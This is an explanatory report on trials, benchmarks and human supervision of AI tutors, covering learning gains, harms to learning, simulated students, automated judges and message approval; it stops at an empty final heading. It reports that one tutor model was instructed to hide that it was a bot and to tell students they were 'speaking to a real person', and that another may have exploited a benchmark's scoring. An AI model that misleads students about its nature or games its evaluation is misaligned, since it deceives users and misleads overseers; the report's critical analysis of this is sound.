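### Trials against ordinary courses

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a Harvard trial that compared an AI tutor made for a physics course with a class in which students worked on problems together. Each undergraduate had one lesson of each kind, in random order. Students learned about twice as much from the AI lesson, according to a test straight afterwards, and they took less time. The website Live in the Future gives the sample as 194 students and the advantage as 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations.

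This result is striking because the tutor was compared with good teaching, but it comes from two lessons at a highly selective university. The tutor's instructions also contained step-by-step solutions, so the model did not have to work out the physics. The students were tested immediately, so the trial does not show whether they would still have been ahead at the end of term.

Trials that lasted a whole semester have been less encouraging. *AI Tutors in Higher Education* tested a tutor that drew its replies from approved course material with about 450 undergraduates, some taught in person and some online. The tutor had no significant effect on their achievement, interest, engagement or confidence in their own ability. *Interact More, Learn More?* also found no significant effect in an introductory marketing course, and students who used the tutor more did no better than those who used it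 less. The two papers are similar enough that they may describe the same experiment. A trial of 450 students could easily miss a gain as small as Khanmigo's, but it would probably have detected one as large as Harvard's.

A trial at the University of Maryland had a worse result. The provost wanted evidence before offering a new AI assistant to all 40,000 students, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), so the university randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses in autumn 2025. The assistant used GPT-4o and searched material that the instructors selected.

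In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared sections of the same course and found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower where students had the AI tutor. Across all courses, the loss was 0.29 SD, which was not statistically significant at the usual level. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

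Students with the assistant also participated much less in their courses' online activities, by 0.90 SD. The activities that declined included discussions, assignments and quizzes, though some of the change in students' online habits may be harmless. For example, a student who asks the assistant when an essay is due doesn't need to open the course page. About 74 per cent of requests to the assistant sought information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7 per cent sought feedback on the student's own work. Some students probably used the assistant instead of doing the practice their instructors had set.

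The trial included 2,379 students, but it randomised only 30 instructors, and the comparison within courses used only some of those instructors. A few strict markers in one group could therefore have shifted the results noticeably. The instructors also graded their own students and knew whether those students had the assistant. A common exam with anonymous marking would have been more convincing.

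The Harvard and Maryland trials may have had such different results partly because students used AI in different ways. At Harvard, the AI tutor delivered the lesson, so students had to work through it. At Maryland, the assistant supplemented an existing course, and students decided whether to use it to practice or to skip some practice.

### Trials in which both groups had software

Few trials compare a general-purpose model directly with an older tutoring system. Stanford SCALE lists 166 entries under randomised trials of AI in education, but many cover other uses, such as help with writing or feedback for teachers.

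*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Taipei that measured what a component of older tutoring systems adds to a chatbot. High school students at ten schools took a five-month Python course with the same chatbot, which withheld answers until they had made an effort. Half worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, a separate algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem, as an intelligent tutoring system would.

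Chung's algorithm estimates each student's starting level, speed of learning and highest level they are likely to reach. After each problem, it updates these estimates using the number of serious attempts and the quality of the student's conversation with the chatbot, both of which a language model judges. It then simulates many possible sequences of problems and sets the first problem from the sequence that should teach the student most. Bayesian knowledge tracing would not have worked well here, because beginners rarely get a program right the first time and the method would have estimated that they never learned.

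On a handwritten exam without devices, students with the algorithm scored 0.15 SD higher, or about 3.5 points out of 100. Nearly all the benefit went to beginners, who gained 0.22 SD. The chatbot also used one of three randomly assigned teaching styles, such as asking students to explain their reasoning or acting as a fellow learner. The style made no detectable difference to exam scores.

Students with the algorithm solved no more problems than the others but spent much longer on them. According to The Hechinger Report, they practised for about an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less in the other group. Chung and colleagues think problems of the right difficulty kept students working. If so, the algorithm produced the gain, but a teacher who doubled practice time another way might get the same result.

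The result is also less certain than it first appears. The main analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. It leaves out 154 final-year students because the algorithm started a month late for them, about halfway through their shortened course. That is a sensible reason to exclude them, but including them reduces the gain to about 0.11 SD, which is not significant at the usual level. Chung and colleagues list three earlier trials that compared adaptive sequences with problems in rising order of difficulty, and none found a significant difference. The largest had 212 students, too few to detect a gain of 0.15 SD reliably.

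Eedi and Google DeepMind ran the trial that comes closest to a direct comparison, in ten British secondary schools from April to July 2026. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports that 1,179 students practised mathematics on Eedi's platform for one class period a week. When they got a question wrong, some received the platform's standard help, while others got a text chat with a human tutor or with an AI tutor whose messages a person approved.

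Students who had chatted with an AI or human tutor got 56 to 58 per cent of similar follow-up questions right, compared with 43 per cent after the standard help. But after ten weeks, those with the AI tutor did no better than those with standard help on Star Maths, a broad standardised test, and those with human tutors did slightly worse. Tutored students had probably covered less material in more depth. Girls seemed to benefit from both kinds of tutoring, while boys may have done worse with them. This result is surprising and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

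The result on the standardised test is less disappointing than it sounds, because a trial of this size could not have detected the likely difference between the two kinds of help. Ten weekly sessions add up to between five and six hours. At the rate of learning in the Tennessee trial, that much practice would raise scores by about 0.04 SD in total, and the difference between the two kinds of help would be even smaller.

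Oreopoulos and his colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small experiment in the same Tennessee district. They randomised whether students had access to an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. Help from the tutor made students more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.

### What the gains amount to

A gain in SD is easier to picture as a change in rank. If scores follow a bell curve, a student who starts exactly in the middle and gains d standard deviations moves to this percentile:

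New percentile = 100 × Φ(d)

Here Φ(d) is the share of a bell curve that lies below d. The table applies the formula to the main trials.

| Trial | What the control group had | Difference | Median student moves from the 50th percentile to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, English | No extra lessons | +0.24 SD | 59th |
| Harvard | A class based on active learning | +0.73 to 1.3 SD | 77th to 90th |
| Maryland, same courses | The course without the assistant | −0.37 SD | 36th |
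| Tennessee, per year | Remedial lessons, often with older software | +0.06 to 0.08 SD | 52nd to 53rd |
| Taipei | The same chatbot with a fixed order of problems | +0.15 SD | 56th |

Students further from the middle change rank less. A gain of 0.15 SD would move a student at the 10th percentile only to the 13th. The size of a gain in SD also depends on whose scores define the SD. In Tennessee, the gain of 0.76 test points per term was 0.04 SD measured against all students in the schools but 0.05 SD measured against the remedial students alone, because their scores were closer together.

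The type of test probably matters as much as the type of tutor. Students made the large gains on questions that closely followed the lesson, both at Harvard and in Eedi's follow-up questions. On standardised tests, students in the Tennessee programme gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, and those using Eedi's AI tutor did no better than those given standard help. Kulik and Fletcher's review found a similar difference for older tutoring systems, with gains of 0.73 SD on tests that closely followed the lesson and 0.13 SD on standardised tests. Oreopoulos and Low put the usual gain from older mathematics practice software in field experiments at 0.05 to 0.20 SD.

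There is no good evidence so far that general-purpose models raise standardised scores more than older software does. They may still do so, because many control students in the Tennessee trial had older software and few students in the treatment group used Khanmigo much.

### Months of schooling

Researchers and companies often convert gains measured in standard deviations (SD) into months or years of schooling, which sounds more concrete. They divide the gain by the amount students are assumed to learn in a year, but they disagree about that amount.

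Schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, gave 6,000 middle school students access to Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less. Accelerate, the research organisation that commissioned the study, equated this with about three months of learning. Barshay points out that the study was not randomised, so Goblins may not have caused the difference.

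| Study | Gain | Claimed equivalent | What 0.1 SD would be worth at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins, Arizona | 0.11 SD | About 3 months | About 3 months |
| Taipei | 0.15 SD | 6 to 9 months | 4 to 6 months |
| Nigeria | 0.31 SD | 18 to 24 months | 6 to 8 months |

A gain of 0.1 SD could therefore be reported as anything from three to eight months of learning, depending on who did the conversion. Some variation is reasonable, because students may learn at different rates in different countries, but readers can't compare two products by the months claimed for them.

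The conversion makes least sense for the Python course. Chung and colleagues based it on estimates of how much students learn in a year of school, but ordinary school teaches little Python to students who are not taking a course in it. They did use the more cautious of two rates; the other would have given about 9 to 12 months. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

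The claim that the Nigerian students gained one and a half to two years of learning depends on the 0.31 SD gain, which includes the questions about AI and computers. At the same rate, the English gain would be worth roughly 14 to 19 months, which is still very large for six weeks. De Simone and colleagues also estimated that students who attended for a full school year would gain 2.2 SD, enough to take a median student to about the 99th percentile. This estimate assumes that every extra day would help as much as the days in the trial, which a six-week trial could not test.

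### What trials seldom measure

Most trials of AI tutors end too soon to show whether students keep what they learned. Chung and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of ChatGPT's effects on learning and found that 31 lasted eight weeks or less. Even the two-year Tennessee trial could not show this, because the first year's gain was so small that the researchers could not have detected what was left of it after the summer.

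Average scores also hide lasting misconceptions. Suppose the chatbot in Taipei had taught 5 per cent of its students a false rule that lowered each of their exam scores by 10 points. The average would have fallen by half a point, or about 0.02 SD, which is far too little for the trial to detect. To find such harm, researchers would have to identify the false statements in the conversations and then test the students who read them.

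Dependence has to be measured differently, because an exam without AI shows what students can do alone but not whether they still try when help is available. The Maryland researchers found that users of the assistant were more likely than other students in the same classes to say that they asked their instructors fewer questions. These students may have been relying on the assistant too much, or it may only have answered their questions.

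Harmful events, such as a missed sign that a student is suicidal, are too rare for trials of this size to measure reliably. If none occurs among n students, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. A trial in which 1,200 students used a tutor without any harmful event would be compatible with a rate of one student in 400, or 100 students in a university of 40,000.

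## Testing tutors that produce free text

Checking every hint in an algebra tutor is a small job. If the tutor has 3,000 message templates and a mathematics teacher spends a minute on each, the work takes 50 hours and doesn't need repeating until someone edits a hint. The publisher can also enter every mistake the rules cover and confirm that the right hint appears.

Testers cannot check every reply a chatbot might give. Even if the chatbot had only two reasonable choices for each word of a 50-word reply, it could answer a single message in about a million billion ways. Testers can only read a sample and estimate how often the rest go wrong.

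### What a clean sample shows

The 3/n limit for trials without a harmful event also applies to messages, as long as they are independent of one another. If a proportion p of all the tutor's messages is harmful, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

In the British classroom trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. If none of 3,617 independent messages is harmful, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful messages is 0.083 per cent, or about 830 per million.

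The real limit is higher, because messages in the same conversation are not independent. A chatbot that accepts 3x = 25 in one reply will probably build on it in the next, while a calm lesson on equations tends to stay harmless. Twenty messages from one lesson give testers less information than one message from each of twenty lessons. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of messages by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of messages per conversation and r is the correlation between them. If m were 20 and r were 0.3, the 3,617 messages would be equivalent to about 540 independent ones, and the limit would rise to 0.56 per cent.

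A sample of ordinary lessons contains very few of the situations that matter most. Suppose one student message in 1,000 hints at suicide, and the tutor mishandles a quarter of those hints. In a sample of 3,617 exchanges, testers would expect fewer than one failure and would have a 40 per cent chance of seeing none. They would need about 300,000 ordinary messages to collect 300 such hints.

It is much quicker to write 300 such messages and send them to the tutor. If it handles all of them well, the upper limit on its failure rate for messages like these is 1 per cent. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, publishes a targeted test like this called DistressBench, which measures how well a model supports users in a crisis. But the limit from a targeted test applies only to the kinds of message the testers thought of.

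### SafeTutors

Targeted tests can also look for harm to learning. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It illustrates harm with a student who is solving 3x + 5 = 20 and asks whether x is 2. A safe tutor has her substitute 2 and check, while an unsafe one writes out the whole solution, which is correct but leaves her nothing to work out.

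Hazra and colleagues distinguish 11 kinds of harm, which they divide into 48 narrower risks. Three language models judged each reply by majority vote. The table gives the results in mathematics for GPT-5-mini, the only commercial model in the test.

| Kind of harm | What the tutor does | Single questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Does the student's thinking for her | 50% | 92% |
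| Epistemic | Makes claims without reasons or sources | 36% | 31% |
| Metacognitive | Discourages her from checking her own work | 66% | 96% |
| Motivational | Makes shortcuts tempting or dulls curiosity | 34% | 94% |
| Developmental and equity | Pitches help at the wrong level or shows cultural bias | 20% | 80% |
| Instructional | Drifts from the aim of the lesson | 21% | 80% |
| Behavioural | Lets her hand over the assignment | 50% | 90% |
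| Ethical | Blurs whose work it is | 21% | 87% |
| Informational | Gives false or misleading information | 12% | 6% |
| Reflective | Never challenges her to weigh other views | 47% | 92% |
| Pedagogical relationship | Encourages blind trust, dependence or attachment | 14% | 88% |

The best-known result is that "pedagogical failures" rose from 17.7 per cent on single questions to 77.8 per cent in conversations, averaged across the models. This category is only the last row of the table and doesn't cover all bad teaching. A single reply can hardly make a student dependent on a tutor, so the low starting figure is unsurprising. Average harm across all 11 kinds rose by about 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in mathematics, while false and misleading information fell from 60.5 to 11.9 per cent. The conversations used different questions from the single-question test, so the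 length of the exchange may not explain the whole change.

GPT-5-mini's results are a better argument for testing whole conversations. Its average score across the three subjects, where higher is worse, rises from 34 per cent on single questions to 76 per cent in conversations. The average for Qwen2.5 72B, an older open model, rises only from 60 to 64 per cent. A school that compared the two on single questions would have preferred GPT-5-mini by a wide margin, even though it did worse than Qwen2.5 72B in conversations.

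Hazra and colleagues wrote the questions to provoke failure and discarded those that seemed too innocent, so these percentages do not estimate how often students would encounter harm in ordinary lessons. Ten of the models were small or older open-weight ones, and stronger models may do better. However, size alone did not reliably help. The largest Qwen2.5 model did better than the smallest on 17 of the 33 combinations of subject and harm, and worse on 14.

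### Tests of teaching quality

Other benchmarks measure how well a model teaches, without trying to provoke it. *MathTutorBench* (2025) covers high school mathematics and tests whether a model can solve problems, understand a student's work and reply as a good teacher would. Models that were better at solving problems were often worse at teaching, and results declined as conversations got longer. Its conversations have at most ten turns, so it may miss faults that develop over a full lesson. It was designed as a quick way to compare models, not as a substitute for studies of learning.

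*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,490 examples from six science and mathematics subjects, and more than half include images of students' work or other material. Experts wrote between 3 and 39 criteria for each example. Meeting an important criterion adds 5 points, meeting a minor one adds 1, and a serious fault subtracts 5.

For a student who wrote 3x = 25, the criteria might award 5 points for noticing that the student added 5 instead of subtracting it, 1 for a friendly tone and 1 for a question about the next step, and deduct 5 for revealing that x is 5. A reply that did all four would score (5 + 1 + 1 − 5)/7, or 29 per cent. The same reply without the answer would score 100 per cent.

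The latest scores on Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard include 68.6 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark, 56.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro, 53.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 53.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 and Gemini 4 have no scores yet. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much older model, scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 55.7, so Google's progress in mathematics does not seem to have carried over to this test. Muse Spark's lead is large, but Meta owns a big stake in Scale AI, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the test.

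Srinivasa and colleagues tried each candidate example on five models and kept it only if at least three scored below 50 per cent. Easy questions, which make up most of a real worksheet, therefore had little chance of being included. Scale Labs' conclusion that even a model scoring 55.7 per cent "fails nearly half of the essential tutoring criteria" is true only of the examples that were kept.

Both benchmarks reward some behaviour whether or not the student needs it. In August 2026 the research institute Ai2 released TutorMoments, a test that tries to correct this. Zhang, Ross and colleagues, in *When Help is Unhelpful*, took transcripts of real mathematics tutoring and asked experienced teachers to mark moments when the student needed more support or was ready for a harder challenge. A model took over as the tutor at each of these moments and continued with a simulated student. The researchers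 gave each model either a plain instruction to tutor well or a detailed one that explained when to help and when to hold back.

| Tutor | Challenged students who were ready, plain prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5% | 53% |

The instructions made more difference than the choice of model, so a school needs results for the product itself.

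The detailed prompt also came close to telling the models how the researchers would score them. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose fourfold, but the difference between its teaching moves when students were ready for a challenge and when they needed support barely changed. It may have begun challenging every student, since the scoring did not penalise challenging those who needed support as long as they also received it. The human tutors in the transcripts challenged ready students only 18 per cent of the time, but Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026) warns against concluding that models teach better than people, because the teachers had looked for moments that the tutors handled badly.

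### Simulated students and automated judges

Most of these tests use language models to play the student, judge the tutor's replies, or both. Researchers can test a hundred versions of a tutor on a simulated student that starts from the same point each time. They can also give the simulated student a deliberately wrong diagnosis, which would be irresponsible to give a struggling child.

Simulated students are a poor likeness of real ones. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues had models predict what middle school students wrote next in real conversations on Eedi. When the student had made a mistake, models that were only instructed to act like a student made the same mistake 1 to 3 per cent of the time. Small models trained on real conversations did so 5 to 8 per cent of the time. Real students wrote about four words per message, while GPT-4.1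 wrote about eleven even after seeing an example conversation. *StudentSim* (2026) cites research in which teachers found simulated students too attentive, too articulate and emotionally flat.

These faults mostly make the tutor look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated students the full original transcript, partly to help them keep their misconceptions, but the students still learned unnaturally easily. A tutor that looks successful with such students may fail with a real one who types "idk" and stops paying attention.

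Even an unrealistic simulated student can show that a tutor gives away answers or accepts a student's mistakes. Testing whether students learn requires real students, and few studies do this. Of the 88 studies of AI tutors that Adak and colleagues coded, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, 10 measured whether people learned, and only one tested whether they remembered the material later or could apply it to something new.

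Longer simulations have the same weakness. Edtech Insiders' *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models* reports that almost none of the systems tested on EduClaw-Bench kept up strong tutoring over 30 simulated days. That result is plausible, since the system must remember a student's progress and space out her practice over a month. However, small errors in how a simulated student learns and forgets can also build up over that time.

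The scoring method can affect results more than the choice of tutor. Lee and colleagues scored the same 2,250 conversations in different ways to find how often the simulated student could solve a new problem afterwards. Requiring an exact match with the expected answer gave a success rate of 42.1 per cent. Using a language model that also gave credit for paraphrases and sound reasoning gave 81.3 per cent. The five tutors differed by less than 7 percentage points under either method. Other language models and human markers mostly agreed with the more generous scoring, so 81.3 per cent is the better estimate of what the simulated students could do, but it does not show what children would learn.

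Judges do not always agree so well. In EduFrameTrap, one of the two judges flagged five times as many replies as the other. On TutorBench, the automated judge's agreement with experts was 0.78, slightly above the experts' agreement with one another (0.75). That is adequate for comparing models, but rare harm is harder to judge. Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of harmful messages and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. If 10 messages in 10,000 are harmful, it will flag about 209, of which 9 are harmful. People can read 209 messages in an afternoon, so the judge saves much work, but its raw count would overstate the number of harmful messages about twentyfold.

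### When the model changes

Even a thorough test describes a product only as it was when tested. The supplier can later change its system prompt or filters, and the model's developer can replace the model. On 8 October 2026, when the TutorMoments scores for Gemini 3.5 Flash were two months old, Google deprecated that model and began automatically routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. It also deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and routed those requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A tutor that relied on either older model could have started using a new one without its supplier changing any code.

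Such changes are routine. Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed a model from February 2025 that the company might switch off as early as February 2026. Google also no longer offers the model from the British trial separately, according to its *LearnLM* documentation, so a school cannot simply buy what the students used.

A newer model is usually better on average but can be worse at an important task. On DistressBench, Muse Spark 1.2 scored 88.4 and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 84.9, a difference well outside the margins of error. A supplier that upgraded for better mathematics could have made its tutor worse at responding to a student in crisis.

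In 2025, England's *Generative AI product safety expectations* called for suppliers to test new versions or models sufficiently before release. The Department for Education's current standards make suppliers responsible for assurance even when a company further up the supply chain has to meet the standard. To comply, a supplier has to watch for notices from the model's developer and test a replacement model before switching to it.

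### A test to repeat after every change

Software engineers use regression tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. A supplier could build one for a tutor from a fixed set of conversations, each stopping just before the tutor's next reply. Both the old and the new version would write that reply. If the script went further, the student's next line may make no sense after a different reply. The supplier would also need some complete conversations with simulated students, because some failures appear only after several replies.

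The results of an update might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Situation (300 conversations each) | A reply passes if it | Old version failed | New version failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary algebra mistake | Finds the mistake and leaves the next step to the student | 24 | 9 |
| An objection to a valid correction | Keeps the correction and explains it | 30 | 18 |
| A request for an answer from a student who has mastered the method | Gives the answer | 21 | 20 |
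| A hint of distress | Directs the student to a person who can help | 0 | 6 |
| All | | 75 | 53 |

The new version failed 29 per cent less often overall, but it failed six students in distress whom the old version had helped. A supplier that looked only at the total would miss this and release the update. If the update had made no real difference, each of those six changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and all six would have gone the same way only about once in 32 times. The supplier should not release the update until it has fixed the problem. It should also set a limit on failures for each situation before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to explain the six failures away.

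Because a tutor's replies vary from run to run, the supplier should run each conversation several times. People should read every reply that an automated judge flags and a random sample of those it passes. The supplier should also retest the judge when its underlying model changes. When Zhang and colleagues moved their judge from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8, they compared both versions with teachers' annotations again and found only small differences.

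Edtech Insiders reported in August 2026 that most education technology companies were not trying to run the published benchmarks on their own products. A school is therefore unlikely to get results like these unless it asks for them, ideally in the contract. It could ask which model version the supplier tested and when, how many conversations covered each situation, how many failed before and after the update, and how often people agreed with the judge. It could also ask how much notice it will get before the model changes.

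A supplier that tests a tutor on the same conversations for years may end up with one that handles those conversations well and others badly, so it should replace some of them regularly. A school can guard against this by keeping a few dozen test conversations of its own, based on mistakes its students make, and not showing them to the supplier. If a tutor passes a set of 30, its true failure rate could still be about 10 per cent, so such a small set cannot show that the tutor is safe, though it can reveal that an update has made the tutor start giving away answers.

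## Supervision by teachers and tutors

During lessons, a chatbot will write replies that nobody has tested, however well its supplier tested it beforehand. Schools therefore also rely on people to supervise it, which is often called keeping a "human in the loop". *Instructional Governance by Design* (2026) points out that this phrase covers several kinds of control and is most useful when it specifies what the person does.

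The form of supervision determines whether anyone can stop a chatbot before it wrongly tells a student that 3x = 25 is correct.

| Form of supervision | What a person does | Can it stop the wrong reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving messages | Reads each draft, then sends, edits or replaces it | Yes |
| Tutoring with advice | Writes to the student, with suggestions from the model | Yes |
| Watching a live class | Looks at a dashboard and helps students who seem stuck | No, but can correct it within minutes |
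| Reviewing logs | Reads conversations after the lesson | No, but can correct it later |
| Responding to alerts | Checks messages that software has flagged | No, and software that looks for danger will not flag algebra |

Teachers can also give a chatbot instructions before the lesson. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) argues that teachers need the authority to configure, adjust and override classroom chatbots because they are responsible for students' learning and safety. But they still have to check whether the chatbot followed their instructions.

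### A trial in which tutors approved every message

In May and June 2025, Google and Eedi ran the best-documented trial of message approval, in five British secondary schools. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 165 students aged 13 to 15 practised mathematics on Eedi's platform. The platform's questions are multiple-choice, and each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception.

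The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a prewritten hint after a mistake and 74 to have a text chat. For each chat, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor working alone or Google's LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The same 17 tutors, nearly all with more than five years' teaching experience, did both jobs. When they supervised LearnLM, they had to revise each of its drafts until they would be satisfied sending it themselves.

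LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors approved 74.4 per cent unchanged, or 76.4 per cent including those with only one or two characters changed, usually to delete an emoji. Of the 926 edits, 44 per cent changed the pace of the conversation, 34 per cent made the message clearer or more accurate, and 20 per cent adjusted its tone. LearnLM often drafted more questions for students who had already found the answer and wanted to move on. In one case, it drafted a question about why a student's correct answer was right, and the tutor replaced the question with a short explanation. The explanation may have kept her from losing patience, but it also did some of her thinking for her, so not every edit was necessarily an improvement.

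The table shows how students did after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier performance.

| Help after a mistake | Right on a second try at the same question | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Students tutored by supervised LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better on the next topic than those with human tutors, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so human tutors may have been slightly better. Eedi's *Launched* calls the trial's findings "signposts, not conclusions". That caution was justified, since AI and human tutors did about equally well in Eedi's larger trial in 2026.

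### What the trial says about safety

After the trial, tutors reviewed the messages they had edited or rewritten and found no harmful content and five factual errors. The paper reports these errors as 0.1 per cent of all 3,617 drafts, but they were 0.5 per cent of the messages reviewed. Tutors did not review the 2,691 drafts they had approved unchanged, which is where any errors they had overlooked would be. The trial therefore cannot support the upper limit on harm that a review of all 3,617 drafts would have supported if it had found no harmful content.

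The size of an edit is also a poor measure of its importance. In one of the five errors, LearnLM misstated a student's answer for the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. Because this edit changed only one character, the paper counts it as a minimal change in its figure of 76.4 per cent.

This trial tested a model whose prompt already contained the student's likely misconception, with a qualified teacher who could replace anything it wrote. It did not test whether AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own", which FutureEd's *Research Notes* concludes from it. In a chat with eight drafts, the tutor would on average have changed two. The model's instructions also told it not to reveal that it was a bot, and one sample reply for rude students said they were "speaking to a real person". This was partly true because a tutor approved each message, but it would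 be false if the model were used without one.

Researchers would need to compare supervised and unsupervised versions of the same AI tutor to measure what supervision adds. A 2026 trial of AI tutoring did not make this comparison. According to its registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), human tutors supervised the model in both groups that used it.

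### Whether supervisors keep paying attention

A tutor who has approved fifty good drafts in a row may read the next one less carefully. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine that is usually right. The 2025 trial did not measure this bias, but some tutors came to like the drafts, and one was disappointed when a chat came without them.

A high approval rate can mean that the drafts are good or that the tutor has stopped checking. Suppose one draft in 100 contains a mistake, and a tutor edits only the mistakes she notices. If she notices 90 per cent of them, she approves 99.1 per cent of drafts, and one draft in 1,000 reaches a student with the mistake still in it. If she later notices only half, her approval rate rises to 99.5 per cent, but five times as many mistakes reach students. A supplier that looked only at approval rates could mistake her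 declining attention for an improvement in the model.

A better check is to put known mistakes into practice sessions, with adults playing the students, and count how many the tutor catches. The supplier should also have someone else read a random sample of the drafts the tutor approved in real lessons.

### The workload of one teacher

If 30 students each send a chatbot 20 messages during a 50-minute lesson, it will write 600 replies, or 12 a minute. A teacher approving them all would have five seconds for each and no time to help anyone in the room. At a more realistic 15 seconds per reply, the work would take two and a half hours, so three people would have to review replies for the whole lesson.

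Eedi's experienced tutors could supervise only a few chats at once. After the 2025 trial, the researchers ran a small simulation in which six tutors handled chats with six others who played students. Tutors writing their own messages could manage 2.3 chats at once, and those supervising LearnLM could manage 3.5. But supervised chats lasted longer, so the number of chats per hour rose only from about 35 to 41. If each chat contained eight messages from LearnLM, as in the trial, each supervising tutor approved between five and six messages a minute.

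Supervision also made up nearly all of the cost. The researchers estimated that a supervised chat cost 86 pence, of which less than half a penny was for the model. A chat with a human tutor and no model cost about £1. A school that checks every message therefore still pays most of the cost of human tutoring.

Eedi's chief impact officer similarly told The 74 that having experts monitor every message is "not a scalable solution". In September 2026 the company began a trial with more than 15,000 students in which the AI tutor writes to them directly and people step in only if a conversation goes wrong. In *Bridging the Gap*, another trial on Eedi's platform, a human tutor joins when a student asks for help. This makes much better use of tutors' time, but students often miss a chatbot's mistakes, and a student who believes a false explanation has no reason to ask for help.

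Approving every message is more practical when students can wait for a reply. *Instructional Governance by Design* describes BoilerTAI, which drafts replies to students' forum posts for teaching assistants to approve. These replies can wait until the afternoon, but a student who needs help during a lesson may give up after a minute.

### When the model advises a human tutor

Tutors can also keep control by writing the messages themselves and consulting the model only when they want to. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Tutor CoPilot* with a company that tutors students in mathematics by online text chat. When a student makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button to see three replies suggested by GPT-4, each based on a different teaching strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question. She can send or edit one, ask for others, or ignore them all.

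The researchers randomly gave 388 of 783 tutors access to the tool for about two months in spring 2024. The tutors taught 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6, most of them from low-income families, in a school district in the southern United States. Students had to pass a short test at the end of a session before moving to the next topic. They passed in 66 per cent of sessions with tutors who had access to the tool and 62 per cent of sessions with tutors who did not.

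Students of lower-rated tutors seemed to gain most, with their pass rate rising from 56 to 65 per cent. This makes sense because experts need suggestions less, but the difference in benefit between lower- and higher-rated tutors was not statistically significant.

Tutors used the tool in 29 per cent of the sessions in which they had it. If it helped only in those sessions, it raised the pass rate there by about 14 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect on end-of-year scores, but most students had few sessions with tutors who had the tool. They estimated that a full year of access would add 0.024 SD, which a trial would need about 16,000 students to detect. One of the lead researchers also worked part-time for the tutoring company.

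The National Student Support Accelerator's *Research on AI Tutoring*, a Stanford summary, says the strongest results so far come from tools built for human tutors. But Stanford researchers also ran the Tutor CoPilot trial, and Harvard's AI tutor had a large effect on an immediate test without a human tutor in each conversation. A better argument for Tutor CoPilot is that a bad suggestion does no harm unless the tutor sends it. A tutor could still become careless and send the first suggestion every time. In interviews, however, some tutors said they had simplified suggestions that were "too smart" for the student's grade, so at least these tutors were reading them critically.

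The tool costs about $20 per tutor a year, not including the tutors' pay. Software can also advise tutors after a session, when they have more time to think. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,030 peer tutors. Automated feedback after each session led learners to reason more, but did not change how evenly tutors and learners shared the talking.

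### Dashboards for a live class

A teacher supervising a class that uses an algebra tutoring program has much less to read than one supervising a class that uses a chatbot. For 30 students and five skills, the program can show her 150 estimates, each the probability that a student has mastered a skill, and colour those below the mastery threshold of 0.95. If twelve students are behind on undoing an addition, she can stop the class and reteach that step. She can review the estimates quickly, but they may be wrong, and answers copied from a chatbot will inflate them.

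A chatbot's conversations do not automatically provide such a table. A supplier can have a language model summarise them, but if the model accepted 3x = 25 as correct, its summary may repeat the mistake and falsely reassure the teacher that the student understands how to solve equations.

Eedi's ordinary platform largely avoids this problem because students also answer multiple-choice questions. Teachers can see the class's common misconceptions and each student's proficiency and effort without relying on a model's interpretation of a chat. Other suppliers could similarly give each student a short problem to solve alone after a conversation.

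### Reading the logs

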